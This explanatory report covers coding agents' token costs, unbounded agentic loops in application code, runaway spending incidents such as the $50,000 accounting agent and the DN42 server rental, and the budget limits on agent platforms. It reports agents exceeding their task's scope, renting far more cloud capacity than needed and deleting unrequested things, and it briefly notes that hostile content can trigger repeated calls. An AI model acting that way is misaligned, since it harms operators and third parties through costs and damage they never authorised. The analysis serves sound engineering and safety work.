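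| Repeats | d_n | Ratio implied by a spread of 1.34 | Ratio measured | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.8 | about 2 | Bai and colleagues |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.5 | about 2.5 | Trivedi and Schmitt |

The three studies therefore roughly agree about ordinary variation, although they used different models and harnesses.

A factor of 30 would be practically impossible with a spread of 1.34, so some tasks must vary much more. In Trivedi and Schmitt's most extreme case, ten runs on identical code used between 1.4 and 10.6 million input tokens. Smékal's design was less likely to produce such cases because it covered one model and five tasks, four of which the agent solved at least 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues had 4,000 model-task pairs, including many failures. Smékal also stopped runs at 120 turns or $4, which cuts off the most expensive ones. In addition, a median across settings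 hides any setting with an unusually wide spread. The designs do not show how much each difference matters.

The wording of the task changed the average cost but not the spread. When Smékal reduced a full specification to a short user story, the cost rose by 29.7% on average, with increases from 13% to 115% depending on the task.

### Cheap and expensive runs of one task

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task by cost to see whether extra spending improved accuracy. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy declined at the higher levels.

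The runs that used more tokens contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. On tasks that all eight models solved, about half the file actions by Kimi-K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made fewer file actions and repeated fewer of them.

This comparison is better than sorting all runs by length, because the model and task are the same within each group of four, but it still does not show that the extra tokens caused failures. An agent that misdiagnoses a bug early on may reread files, try several edits and submit a wrong repair. The misdiagnosis would then explain both the high token use and the failure, and stopping the agent sooner would save tokens without preventing the failure. Some repetition is also necessary, since an agent whose edit fails a test has good reason to reopen the file. High token use is therefore poor evidence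 of good work, but these results do not show that a lower cap would raise accuracy.

Whether failed runs are longer or shorter than successful ones can depend on which runs are compared. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Across tasks, an agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones, but among different agents' runs on the same task, the failed runs tended to be shorter. The first comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, while the second mixes weak and strong agents.

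How the agents used their steps was more informative. On a task that needed a one-line fix, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions, made a single edit, tested it and succeeded. An agent using GPT-4 took 36 actions, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. Across the whole set, agents that gathered context before editing and put more effort into testing succeeded more often, so some of the extra steps in longer runs are worthwhile.

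Trivedi and Schmitt built pairs of repositories that behave identically but differ in how tidy the code is. On the tidier versions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, but it used only 7% fewer input tokens. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the tidier code and 92.1% on the messier code. At least on these mostly solvable tasks, the revisits look more like a result of hard-to-follow code than a cause of failure.

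### Spending on tasks that no model solved

All eight models in the study by Bai and colleagues failed on the same 100 tasks and solved the same 230. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than 500,000 extra tokens per task on the tasks they failed compared with those they solved, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra. Bai and colleagues suggest that models cannot reliably recognize a task they cannot solve, so they keep exploring and retrying, and that some models do this much more than others.

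The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with others. The two sets contain different tasks, and the failed ones may require more reading from any agent. Kimi-K2 also uses an average of over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same tasks, so its larger increase is partly to be expected. GPT-5's small increase does not prove that it recognized a hopeless task, because an agent that confidently submits a wrong repair also stops early.

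An agent working on a task it can't solve may see no obvious sign that it should give up. All 19 agents studied by Mehtiyev and Assunção failed on the same 55 of 500 tasks. These tasks made up 11% of the set and used 12.4% of the computation. Twelve of them required changing at most ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten, but it still got the repair wrong.

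In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models notice that a run is failing. They recorded complete runs in four settings, including SWE-bench and a box-pushing puzzle, then showed each model its own runs up to a given turn. The model had to either estimate a range for how much more of the budget it would need or declare the task impossible. After 60% of the budget was gone, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time on runs that later failed. Most warnings of failure came in the last fifth of the run.

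Although these warnings came late, stopping a run whenever the model declared the task impossible would have saved 28 to 64% of the tokens in failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

### Choosing a budget in advance

An operator who could predict how many tokens a task would use could set a suitable budget before the run. Bai and colleagues had each agent inspect the code and estimate how many tokens the repair would take, without attempting it. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those estimates accounted for about 15% of the variation in actual use between tasks.

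Every model also tended to underestimate its token use, especially for input tokens. The prompt included a worked example that estimated about 1.27 million tokens, which could have lowered the models' estimates. But when Bai and colleagues removed the example for two of the models, the underestimates became more severe and no correlation exceeded 0.22. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as much on estimating as on the repair, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much.

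Human ratings of difficulty are only a rough guide to token use. Of the tasks experts expected to take a developer less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task expected to take over an hour.

A cap set at the agent's own estimate would therefore interrupt many runs that were going well. Asking for a range does not solve the problem. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked models for ranges that should have contained the actual cost 90% of the time, but they did so only 52.7% of the time. TokenCast, a small predictor trained on past runs, reached 82.0%, but its ranges were about twice as wide.

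Forecasts of token use improve once a run is under way. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, TokenCast's forecasts at the start were off by 144,000 tokens on average, hardly better than the model's own forecasts, which were off by 152,000. During a run, TokenCast's average error in forecasting the remaining token use was 80,000 tokens, compared with 126,000 for the model. This favors a generous initial limit that the harness revises as results come in. When Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded runs, stopping rules based on the updated forecasts used 21.3% fewer tokens than fixed budgets, while the same share of runs reached their recorded end. The replay did not measure whether those runs had solved their tasks.

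Another option is to pay for a trial run. In Smékal's experiment, predictions of a new task's cost based only on other tasks had a median error of 161%. After one trial run costing 11 cents, the error for other descriptions and effort levels of the same task fell to 36%. A budget still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the average cost in 90% of these settings, and individual runs vary around that average. A trial run makes most sense for work that an agent will repeat many times.

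Smékal also set the cap too low at first, stopping runs at 60 turns although the median run on each task took between 12 and 38. The cap interrupted 112 runs, particularly those with sparse task descriptions. When Smékal reran them with a limit of 120 turns, 108 completed successfully.

### Tasks that take hours

SWE-bench repairs are short by 2026 standards. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 projects, such as writing a C compiler or rebuilding a chat application, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. Each of 13 combinations of model and harness ran five times on each project. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, compared with the roughly 4 million that Trivedi and Schmitt cite for a SWE-bench Verified task. The median was 7.6 million, since a minority of very large runs pulled up the average, the largest using 877.4 million. Model output made up about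 0.5% of the total. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks.

The harness greatly affected how many tokens a model used. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run in Terminus 2, an open-source harness, and 4.8 million in Codex. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million in Terminus 2 and 21.9 million in Claude Code. Bai and colleagues ranked models using a single harness, so their ranking may not hold in another one.

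Runs that used more tokens again did not succeed more often. Desai and colleagues ranked the runs on each task by token use and found that the lowest fifth succeeded 11.3% of the time and the highest fifth 8.3%. This ranking mixes different models and harnesses. The pattern also varied by task. On one task, failed runs used about four times as many tokens as successful ones, while on another they used nearly the same number.

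Exact repetition was common in some harnesses. In Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeated an earlier call with the same arguments, compared with 4% in Claude Code. One run made 877 identical calls in a row. Rerunning a test after an edit also counts as a repeat, so not all repeats were wasteful. Clearly wasteful calls, such as duplicate reads of a file or edits that changed nothing, made up 6 to 18% of the total, depending on the harness.

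Desai and colleagues also classified 526 failed runs by cause. The agents, which had no information about their time limits, ran out of time in 31.4% of the runs and stopped prematurely in 7.6%.

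## Unbounded loops in the code of agent applications

Researchers cap the turns, time or spending of the agents they test, so even a run that makes no progress ends. Developers of real applications have to add a cap themselves, and some leave it out or put it where it has no effect. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote IAL-Scan, a program that looks for this fault, and ran it on the code of 6,549 agent projects. Their paper, *When Agents Do Not Stop*, reports 68 confirmed cases in 47 of the projects.

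### Infinite agentic loops

Hou and colleagues call the fault an infinite agentic loop, meaning a path through a program that can repeatedly trigger model calls, tool calls or other agent steps with no effective limit. "Infinite" here means that nothing guarantees an end, though most runs through such code probably finish normally. The term refers to the flaw in the code, which allows a run that has gone wrong (a runaway loop) to continue.

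An ordinary loop that resizes 100 photos ends after 100 passes, which is clear from the code. If a mistake makes such a loop endless, the program usually hangs in the first test. An agentic loop continues or stops depending on what the model or a tool returns, so it can pass every test and still run for hours on an unusual request.

Suppose the model has a fixed chance of requesting another call after each result. If that chance is 50%, the probability of 20 more calls in a row is about one in a million, but at 95% it is 36%. A broken search tool could push the chance toward the higher figure. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, most agents kept searching a dead source until they reached their action limit, and without that limit nothing would have forced them to stop. An attacker may also be able to cause repeated calls by supplying a document or web page that influences the model's output.

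The loop itself serves a purpose. According to Moonshot AI's guide to tool calls for its Kimi models, the sample code loops because the model typically needs more than one call, first to search and then to open pages.

### The web-search loop in bisheng

One of the confirmed cases is in bisheng, an open-source platform on which companies build AI applications. Star History's *dataelement/bisheng* lists about 12,100 stars for it on GitHub, where users star projects they like. One function in bisheng sends requests to Moonshot AI's models, which have a built-in search tool named `$web_search`. In shortened form, the function works like this:

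1. `finish_reason = None` records that the model has not replied yet.
2. `while finish_reason is None or finish_reason == "tool_calls"` opens the loop. The program checks this condition before every pass.
3. `self.llm._generate(messages, …)` sends the whole history to the model. This line costs money each time it runs.
4. The program reads a new `finish_reason` from the reply. The value is "tool_calls" if the model has requested a tool, and normally "stop" if it has answered.
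5. For each request for `$web_search`, two `messages.append(…)` lines add the model's reply and a tool message to the history.
6. If a request names any other tool, `break` skips the remaining requests.
7. The program goes back to line 2.

Only the model's reply or an error can end this loop. The function has no limit on passes, tool calls or time. Counting the passes and exiting the loop at 20 would add one.

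The `break` in line 6 exits only the inner loop over the tool requests. If the model's first request is for an unknown tool, the program adds nothing to the history and `finish_reason` is still "tool_calls", so the outer loop sends the model the same text again. The model may well make the same request.

The sample code in Kimi's web search guide has the same `while` condition and also lacks a cap, so bisheng's developers may have adapted it. The sample handles unknown tools better because it adds an error message to the history, where the model can read it.

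The cost of such a loop can rise quickly. In the guide's example, a single search added 13,046 tokens to the prompt, and Moonshot AI also charges a fee per search. If every search added 13,000 tokens and they all stayed in the history, 20 searches would use about 2.7 million input tokens. After about 76 searches, the history would fill Kimi K3's one-million-token context window and the next request would fail, but by then the loop would have used 38 million input tokens. In the unknown-tool case, the history doesn't grow, so the context window doesn't stop the loop.

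### Retrying an empty answer

NVIDIA's virtual assistant for customer service has a similar fault. Its main function calls the model inside a `while True` loop. If the reply contains neither a tool request nor any text, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and calls the model again. Otherwise it leaves the loop. Retrying once is sensible, but the code doesn't limit the number of retries. If something in the conversation causes the empty replies, the next reply may be empty too.

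Almost the same lines appear in *Build a Customer Support Bot*, a tutorial from the company behind LangChain and LangGraph, which are widely used frameworks (libraries of ready-made code) for building agents. Developers copy code from tutorials, so an unbounded loop in one tutorial can end up in many applications.

### Limits in the wrong place

Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, a mathematical description of agent programs, proves what a limit guarantees. A loop with a cap of n ends after at most n passes, provided that every model call and tool call inside it also ends. If each pass makes one call and no call costs more than c, the run costs at most

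n × c.

With 20 passes and one cent per call, a run can cost at most 20 cents. This guarantee covers only what happens inside the capped loop, and it holds only if each pass is finite.

Hou and colleagues give an example in which the repetition happens outside the capped loop. An agent writes a draft, and an evaluator, often a second model, accepts it or sends it back. If the developer has capped the agent at 10 turns, each rejection gives it another 10, so after 50 rejections it could have taken 510 turns without exceeding its cap. The developer also needs to cap the number of drafts. A limit of 5 drafts would hold the agent to at most 50 turns.

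The retry loop in the tutorial's assistant runs inside a single pass. LangGraph represents an agent as a graph, in which nodes do the work and edges determine which node runs next. According to LangChain's documentation, LangGraph's built-in recursion limit counts "super-steps", and nodes that run in parallel share one super-step. Because the retry loop is entirely within one node, LangGraph counts one step however many times the loop calls the model, and the limit never takes effect. The loop violates Liu's condition that each pass must end.

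A limit can also apply to the right code path but be too high to help. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a question on LangChain's forum, nirgi describes a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls that finished under a recursion limit of 50. According to a reply, a round of tool calls counts as one step however many calls it contains, so the run took about 33 to 35 steps. LangGraph's default limit has been 10,007 super-steps since version 1.1.4. An agent that alternates between a model node and a tool node could call the model about 5,000 times before reaching that limit.

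### How IAL-Scan works

IAL-Scan is a static analyzer, a program that examines code without running it. A simple search for `while` would find far too many harmless loops and miss many agentic ones. LangChain's help page *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* shows an endless workflow that contains no loop statement. One line adds an edge from node a to node b, and the next adds an edge from b back to a.

The analysis therefore starts by translating each project into a common set of facts. Hou and colleagues wrote rules for eight frameworks (LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, LlamaIndex, OpenAI Agents SDK, Google ADK and Semantic Kernel), so that a model call or a turn limit becomes the same kind of fact whatever each framework names it. For bisheng's loop, the facts are:

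| Kind of fact | In bisheng |
|---|---|
| Unit of code | the function for Moonshot AI's models |
| Controller | the `while` loop, whose condition depends on the model's reply |
| Invocation | the model call, marked as costly |
| State update | the lines that add to the history, marked as growing |
| Exit | a reply without a tool request |
| Limit | none |

IAL-Scan then connects these facts in a graph. An arrow means that one piece of code can lead to another through a function call, a workflow edge, a tool call, a retry after an error or a handoff to another agent. A feedback path appears as a group of points where following the arrows can lead back to the start. IAL-Scan keeps a group only if an agent can reach it and it contains agent steps, costly calls or a growing history. It drops familiar harmless loops, such as those that read a list page by page.

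For each remaining path, IAL-Scan identifies what determines whether execution continues, which may be a fixed value, the model's output, a tool's result, an error or something outside the program. An exit that depends on the model does not count as a limit. IAL-Scan then checks whether a limit applies to the controller or to a part of the program that contains the whole path. A cap on the agent in the drafting example would fail this test because the evaluator's loop lies outside the agent. A suitable default limit in the framework would pass.

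Last, a language model, GPT-5.5, filters the results. It receives the code around each path and may only suggest reasons to discard the path, such as a firm limit that the analysis missed or code used only in tests. IAL-Scan accepts a reason only if the code supports it.

On the 264 projects in which the full version had found candidates, removing the rules for frameworks raised the number of reports from 74 to 276, but those reports included only 61 of the 68 confirmed faults.

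### What the scan found

The projects were Python applications with at least one GitHub star, totaling 33.4 million lines of code. Hou and colleagues left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. The analysis produced 340 candidates, which the language model narrowed to 74 reports. Two of the researchers then independently read the code behind each report and agreed on 94.6%. After discussing the rest, they confirmed 68 of the 74 reports (91.9%).

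| Pattern | Faults | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool-call loops without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Chat between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the agent without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The planner in a project called LiteRAG asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the program can read the reply. When the program can't read a reply, the planner discards the error, so nothing outside the loop can respond to it. A second check can reject a readable plan and repeat the same model call. If the model kept getting the format slightly wrong, the planner would loop indefinitely.

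In a chat between agents, each agent's message prompts the next agent to reply. Some applications end the conversation when a message contains an agreed phrase. An agent that never writes the phrase, or words it differently, keeps the conversation going unless there is also a turn limit.

LangGraph accounted for 23 of the faults and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, for 22. Hou and colleagues don't report how many of the 6,549 projects use each framework, so these counts don't show that the two are riskier than the other six. Some of the LangGraph loops may also end in practice. The recursion limit would stop a cycle between nodes but not one inside a single node, and the published counts don't separate the two.

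The researchers judged that 65 of the 68 faults could run up model costs and tie up the model service. Only 19 could fill the context window, so in most cases the run would not stop by running out of context.

The loops in all six false alarms had limits that were hard for the analysis to find. In two workflows, a counter outside the loop body ended the loop. Another agent relied on its framework's default limit of three iterations, and an exchange between agents in a fourth project always ended after two turns.

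### How common the fault is

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, so agents that can loop without limit seem to be uncommon, at least in public Python projects, though the true share is probably higher. Hou and colleagues used two other systems, OpenAI's Codex and a language model that read the files one at a time, to look for missed cases in the 264 projects with candidates. These systems flagged 239 more places in the code, seven of which were real faults. Nobody searched the other 6,285 projects for missed cases.

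The filter also discards some real faults. When the researchers reran it twice on the same 340 candidates, it kept 64 and then 60 of the 68 real faults. Three other language models kept between 41 and 54. The original run kept all 68 only because the researchers drew the list from its reports.

Liu's study suggests a higher figure. It checked 835 agent configuration files, which specify settings such as the model, the prompt and the tools. Of these, 483 had no tool for ending the run. But the framework handles stopping for 300 of those files, and another 95 set a maximum number of iterations. That leaves 88 files, or 10.5% of the total, with no stopping mechanism that Liu's program could find.

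The 10.5% and the 0.7% measure different things. A configuration file often defines only part of an agent, and Python code defines the rest. Liu checked 50 warnings of other kinds by hand, and in 23 of them the project's code or settings supplied the item reported as missing. Including the Python code in the analysis removed 22 of these 23 false alarms. Liu estimates that under 5% of the 88 are false alarms, but none of the 50 hand-checked warnings was of the same kind as the 88. An agent without a special tool for stopping can also often end its run by answering.

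### Runs that repeat within their limits

Hou and colleagues excluded runs that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. An agent capped at 200 calls passes IAL-Scan's test even if it runs the same search 200 times.

Detecting this requires a record of the run. *DeLoop* (2026), a paper on training agents to avoid repetition, counts a step as a repeat if both the call and its result match those of an earlier step. In one example, an agent using Qwen3-8B has to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found as visited, so it gets the same coordinates each time, and the second and third searches count as repeats.

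The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) uses a simpler test that flags consecutive calls with the same tool and arguments. It misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls, which *DeLoop*'s definition would catch. It can also flag an agent that is checking whether a slow job has finished, even when the result changes each time.

### Faults without a bill

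A confirmed case means that two researchers read the code and found no effective limit, not that anyone's agent ran out of control. How often these faults cause trouble depends on how often a model or tool keeps returning output that continues the loop, and researchers can't determine that from the code alone. Some of the code may never serve customers in its published form. NVIDIA's *AI Virtual Assistant for Customer Service* describes the assistant as a reference architecture, provided "as is". A company that builds on it could add the missing retry limit before deploying it, or deploy the loop unchanged.

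## Runs that kept spending until someone noticed

A loop without a limit costs nothing extra until a run gets stuck in it. In four published cases, runs got out of control, with losses ranging from a week's usage allowance to about $50,000. Two agents repeated work without making progress, one user's setup kept launching more sessions, and one agent rented far more computing power than its task required. Only the repeated work is strictly a loop, and a cap on the calls in a single run may do little to limit the other two problems.

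### An accounting agent and a missing value

A global financial-services company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and let it read and change the billing databases directly. One record contained a corrupted null value. A null marks a missing entry and often causes errors in programs that expect a number or a date. The agent called a formatting tool on the record, the tool failed, and the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 API calls (requests to an outside service) and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges.

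The case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, based on its own field observations. Pogorelec (2026) covered it in a news report, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and the details above come from Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. Churchill, who runs a company that operates agents, was retelling the published case, so the three accounts amount to one source. The affected company's name is not public. Churchill says the run was eventually "caught", but not how or by whom.

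The totals imply an average of about $3.30 per call, enough to buy more than 800,000 tokens of uncached input at Claude Opus 5.5's starting price of $4 per million. Either the agent was sending an enormous history each time, or much of the bill was for services other than the model. More than 15,000 calls in an hour is also odd for a simple retry loop. That is over four per second, faster than a large model usually replies, so many of the calls probably ran at the same time. Churchill calls the loop "recursive", which would fit an agent whose attempts set off further attempts.

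The agent should have stopped when the formatting tool failed. After a few attempts, it could have set the record aside for a person and continued with the rest of the ledger. At the average price, 20 calls would have cost about $67.

### Nine hours of planning

OpenAI's Codex can get stuck without any sign of a broken tool. In *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Doom666 describes asking Codex for a fairly small change to an existing project. Codex repeatedly announced what it was going to change and then compacted its history. At times it returned to problems it had already fixed. Doom666 went to sleep expecting it to finish, but by morning the change was still not done. Codex had apparently been running for about nine hours, and the weekly usage allowance had dropped from 100% to 0%.

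After the allowance renewed, Doom666 continued in the same chat, saw the same pattern and stopped the run. Codex then made the change quickly in a new chat in the same project, so the most likely cause is the old chat's history.

Doom666 suspects that the old chat was always close to the limit of its context window. If so, each compaction freed so little room that a few more steps triggered the next one. The shortened history may also have left out which changes were finished, so the model planned them again, a risk Yang and colleagues raised for compressed memory. We can't tell from one successful restart which explanation is right, because a new chat removes both problems.

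A harness that looks for identical tool calls could miss this kind of loop, because the agent was largely rewriting its plans, which are text rather than tool calls. A check on results, such as pausing the run after an hour with no requested change completed, would have had a better chance of catching it. The only limit the run seems to have reached was the weekly allowance. That cap is enforced, but it covers everything the user does in a week, so a single small task could use all of it.

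### Codex sessions that kept restarting

A second Codex user lost an allowance in a different way. The user regularly ran several agents at once for programming, reviews and image generation, and had completed larger jobs earlier in July 2026. On July 29, the Codex app on Windows became so slow that the computer was barely usable. The window went blank or restarted repeatedly, and the app prompted the user to log out and back in. Afterwards, the old sessions resumed instead of appearing as finished or canceled.

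In a forum post titled *GPT-5.6*, the user published these counts from the logs on the computer:

| Event | Count | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Model or API calls | about 25,660 | under 16 hours |
| Completed images | 0 | the same period |
| Sessions launched | about 280 | about 32 hours |
| Starts of one particular session | 76 | 29.3 hours |
| Context compactions | 399 | July 29 |

The sessions kept checking whether an image was ready, but none reached the step that generates one. A single session made 2,056 calls in 15.7 hours, or one every 27 seconds. That is only 8% of the total, so most of the waste came from the number of sessions running. Several sessions compacted their histories 13 or 14 times within one minute.

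The user believes the app was stuck in a cycle of restarting and compacting. Large batches of sessions had started automatically rather than at the user's request, which the user considers only a clue to the cause. The logs contained no errors about logins, quotas, rate limits or image generation, so an agent or harness that stops only on such an error would have kept running.

Some of the post's figures are inconsistent. It gives an average of 5.5 minutes between starts for the session that started 76 times, but 76 starts in 29.3 hours is one every 23 minutes. It also puts 20 hours of activity inside a window of less than 16. The user corrected another figure in the post. They had first described all of the roughly 9.31 billion tokens that the models processed over a longer period as billed, but 97.9% were cached history that the models reread.

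Even at a tenth of the ordinary price, as on most Claude models, that rereading would make up about 82% of the input cost.

The usage allowance renewed at about 12:15 p.m. on July 29 and ran out again by about 4 a.m. the next day, before the work was done. In the post, the user asks OpenAI whether Codex has any way to stop a session after thousands of calls without a result.

### Renting servers to scan a hobby network

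DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practice the technology that runs the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, an agent with the username JertLinc3522 asked DN42's administrators for help joining. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) reproduces the request. The agent's user wanted an index of the network by the following week, when the agent's access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS) would expire. AWS rents out servers and charges by use. The administrators told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the request.

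Building this kind of index requires a port scan, in which a program contacts many addresses to see which services respond. Such scans are fairly common on DN42, and many participants don't mind them. Participants estimated that a $5-a-month rented server could have done the work.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent planned on a very different scale, deciding to scan at 20 gigabits per second with spare capacity in case a server failed. It chose five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors and a 22.5-gigabit connection, and added load balancers and other services. One server could have carried the planned traffic, with a second as the spare.

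The agent then submitted its setup template several times. The template listed a group of resources for AWS to create, so the repeated submissions duplicated the whole group. The operator noticed about a day later, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894. "Bankrupted" in Lan Tian's title looks like a joke, and Lan Tian filed the story under "Fun".

The large servers may explain only a small part of the bill. At $2 an hour each, five would cost $240 a day, so the duplicates, network traffic and other services would have to account for most of the rest. The repeated submissions therefore seem to have multiplied the cost of an already excessive purchase, although InfoQ gives no reason for them.

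The agent's instructions restricted its coding but not its spending. It told the DN42 administrators that it could not write code in their repository without its user's explicit permission, yet it had full access to the AWS account and could rent servers there. If it had been required to ask before spending more than, say, $20, the operator would have learned of the plan before the first server started.

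AWS's cost figures can lag behind actual spending by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts use the same figures, so the operator could not have relied on either for a quick warning. The accounting agent was spending more than $800 a minute, so even an alert an hour late would have come after most of the money was gone.

### Why a cap on calls is not enough

Liu's guarantee that a capped loop costs at most n × c holds for the accounting agent if the cap covers all its attempts, including any that ran at the same time. The other two mechanisms each break a condition of the guarantee.

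With parallel sessions, the cap has to cover all of them together. If s sessions can each make n calls at a cost of up to c per call, the limit is

s × n × c.

A cap of 1,000 calls per session would still allow 280 sessions to make 280,000 calls in total, about eleven times as many as appear in the Codex user's logs. The count might also return to zero when a session restarts, as the drafting agent's did after each rejection.

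For rented resources, no highest cost per call exists, because the charges continue after the call has finished. If the agent rents k servers at a price of p per hour and nobody shuts them down for h hours, the bill is

k × p × h.

This formula doesn't include the number of tool calls. An agent can rent a hundred servers with one call and then stop, and a harness that monitors only the loop would report a short, successful run. The charges continue after the run ends unless someone shuts down what the agent started.

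### Harm other than money

The accounting agent also disrupted live business transactions. A day of wrong or missing transactions could well have hurt the company more than the $50,000 did, though no published figure exists for that damage. A stuck agent that could only read the ledger would still have run up a bill, but it could not have changed the billing records. Churchill suggests letting such an agent propose corrections and having a person or a second check apply them.

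On DN42, volunteers who had never agreed to work with the agent spent time answering it. The community banned it and adopted a rule that only real people may take part. The operator, however, concluded that "next time a better agent is needed".

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a catalog of agent failures by the data security company Cyera, lists 30 incidents in which an agent's actions disrupted a service or a physical system. They include runaway loops that brought down services, stranded robotaxis, and cloud outages that began when an agent recreated resources. The clearest pattern Cyera found in the catalog, though, was coding agents deleting things nobody had asked them to delete.

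### Unbounded consumption as a security risk

Nobody attacked the accounting agent, but hostile content can also cause needless calls. Security specialists call the wider problem "unbounded consumption", meaning that an AI system uses resources without an effective limit. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks it sixth in its 2026 top ten for applications built on language models, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*. The cost patterns that Capstone attributes to Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint include runaway loops and "denial of wallet", an attack meant to run up the victim's bill.

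Stolen access can produce a similar bill without any malfunctioning agent. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day after attackers took access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models. A check for repeated steps would not help in this case, since the attackers' requests may all have been different and useful to them. A spending limit would help with both stolen keys and malfunctioning agents.

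### How often runs get out of control

These cases can't show how common runaway runs are, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs that ended normally. The four published cases could be the only ones that happened, or they could be four out of 40,000, which would make runaway runs a routine expense of using agents rather than a curiosity.

These cases are also unusual, which is why they were published. The accounting bill was large, the DN42 agent argued with strangers in public, and both Codex users lost an entire allowance. If a run wastes $3 on repeated searches and then answers, its user probably never finds out. Companies have little reason to publicize their own failures, and Mandiant named neither the company nor the agent. Small and private losses are therefore likely to be missing, so the published cases don't reliably show the typical loss.

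Repeated press coverage, on the other hand, can make these incidents seem more common than they are. A reader who sees the $50,000 bill in a consultancy's report, a news article and a company's blog may remember three incidents. InfoQ reports seeing a repeating pattern in AI-related cloud bills, but the two incidents it describes in detail are the DN42 scan and the key theft.

OWASP's ranking also doesn't show how often agents keep spending without making progress, because it only compares risks with one another. AI providers and cloud companies are in a better position to measure this. They could count the runs that reach a limit without finishing and check a random sample of them for lack of progress. Runs that waste money but still finish would need a separate check.

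## Spending limits built into agent platforms

The agents in these incidents kept spending until a person noticed or an allowance ran out. Most agent platforms now let developers set limits that take effect sooner. Anthropic offers an advisory token budget, called a task budget, and an enforced dollar cap, called a session budget.

### Task budgets

A task budget gives Claude a token allowance for everything it does in response to one user message. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the company's servers insert a countdown into the conversation, much like the Budget Tracker's, and update it as Claude writes and reads tool results. The run doesn't automatically stop at zero, but Anthropic expects Claude to pace itself and finish with a summary of its findings. Claude may go over the budget if interrupting an action would be more disruptive than completing it.

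The countdown includes only tokens that are new to the run. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks code for security problems. It writes 5,000 tokens before its first tool result arrives. That result adds 2,800, and the agent's next step adds 4,000. The second result adds 1,200 and the final report 6,000, for a total of 19,000.

A task budget doesn't count rereading, so the bill can grow faster than budget use. In the earlier cost example, going from 5 calls to 50 would use about ten times as much of the budget but cost about 15 times as much, even with caching. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has a token limit that does count rereading, so it reflects the bill more closely, but a long run reaches it much sooner.

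Anthropic recommends running typical tasks without a budget and adding up the tokens Claude writes and the tool results it reads in each one. It suggests starting with a budget at the 99th percentile of these totals, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds. The minimum budget is 20,000 tokens. Measuring use this way is safer than asking the agent for an estimate, since the models Bai and colleagues tested tended to underestimate their token use.

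A budget that is far too small can make an agent stop too soon. A June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Task budgets* warned that Claude might then refuse the task, narrow it drastically or stop early with a partial result.

If the budget runs out, the user can reply "Continue" to start a new one. For now, the earlier history counts against the new budget as long as it stays in the context.

Task budgets are in beta on Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and several older models, but not on Sonnet 5 or Haiku 4.5. They don't work in Claude Code or in Managed Agents, where Anthropic runs the harness for the developer.

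### Session budgets

In Managed Agents, the developer sets a maximum cost, called a session budget, when creating a session. Anthropic's *Session budgets* lists what counts toward it: model tokens at public prices, web searches at $10 per thousand, and running time at $0.08 an hour. Because tokens are counted at public prices, a customer with a negotiated discount reaches the cap before their actual bill reaches that amount. The agent can use any model that has a public price.

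The platform checks the total cost before each request to the model. Once the total reaches the cap, the platform sends no more requests and pauses the session with its history and files intact. A request already under way still finishes, so the total can slightly exceed the cap. Agents working in parallel within a session share one cap, and each may finish one request after the total reaches it.

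When the developer raises or removes the cap, the agent continues where it stopped, without needing a new message. A session created without a budget can't get one later.

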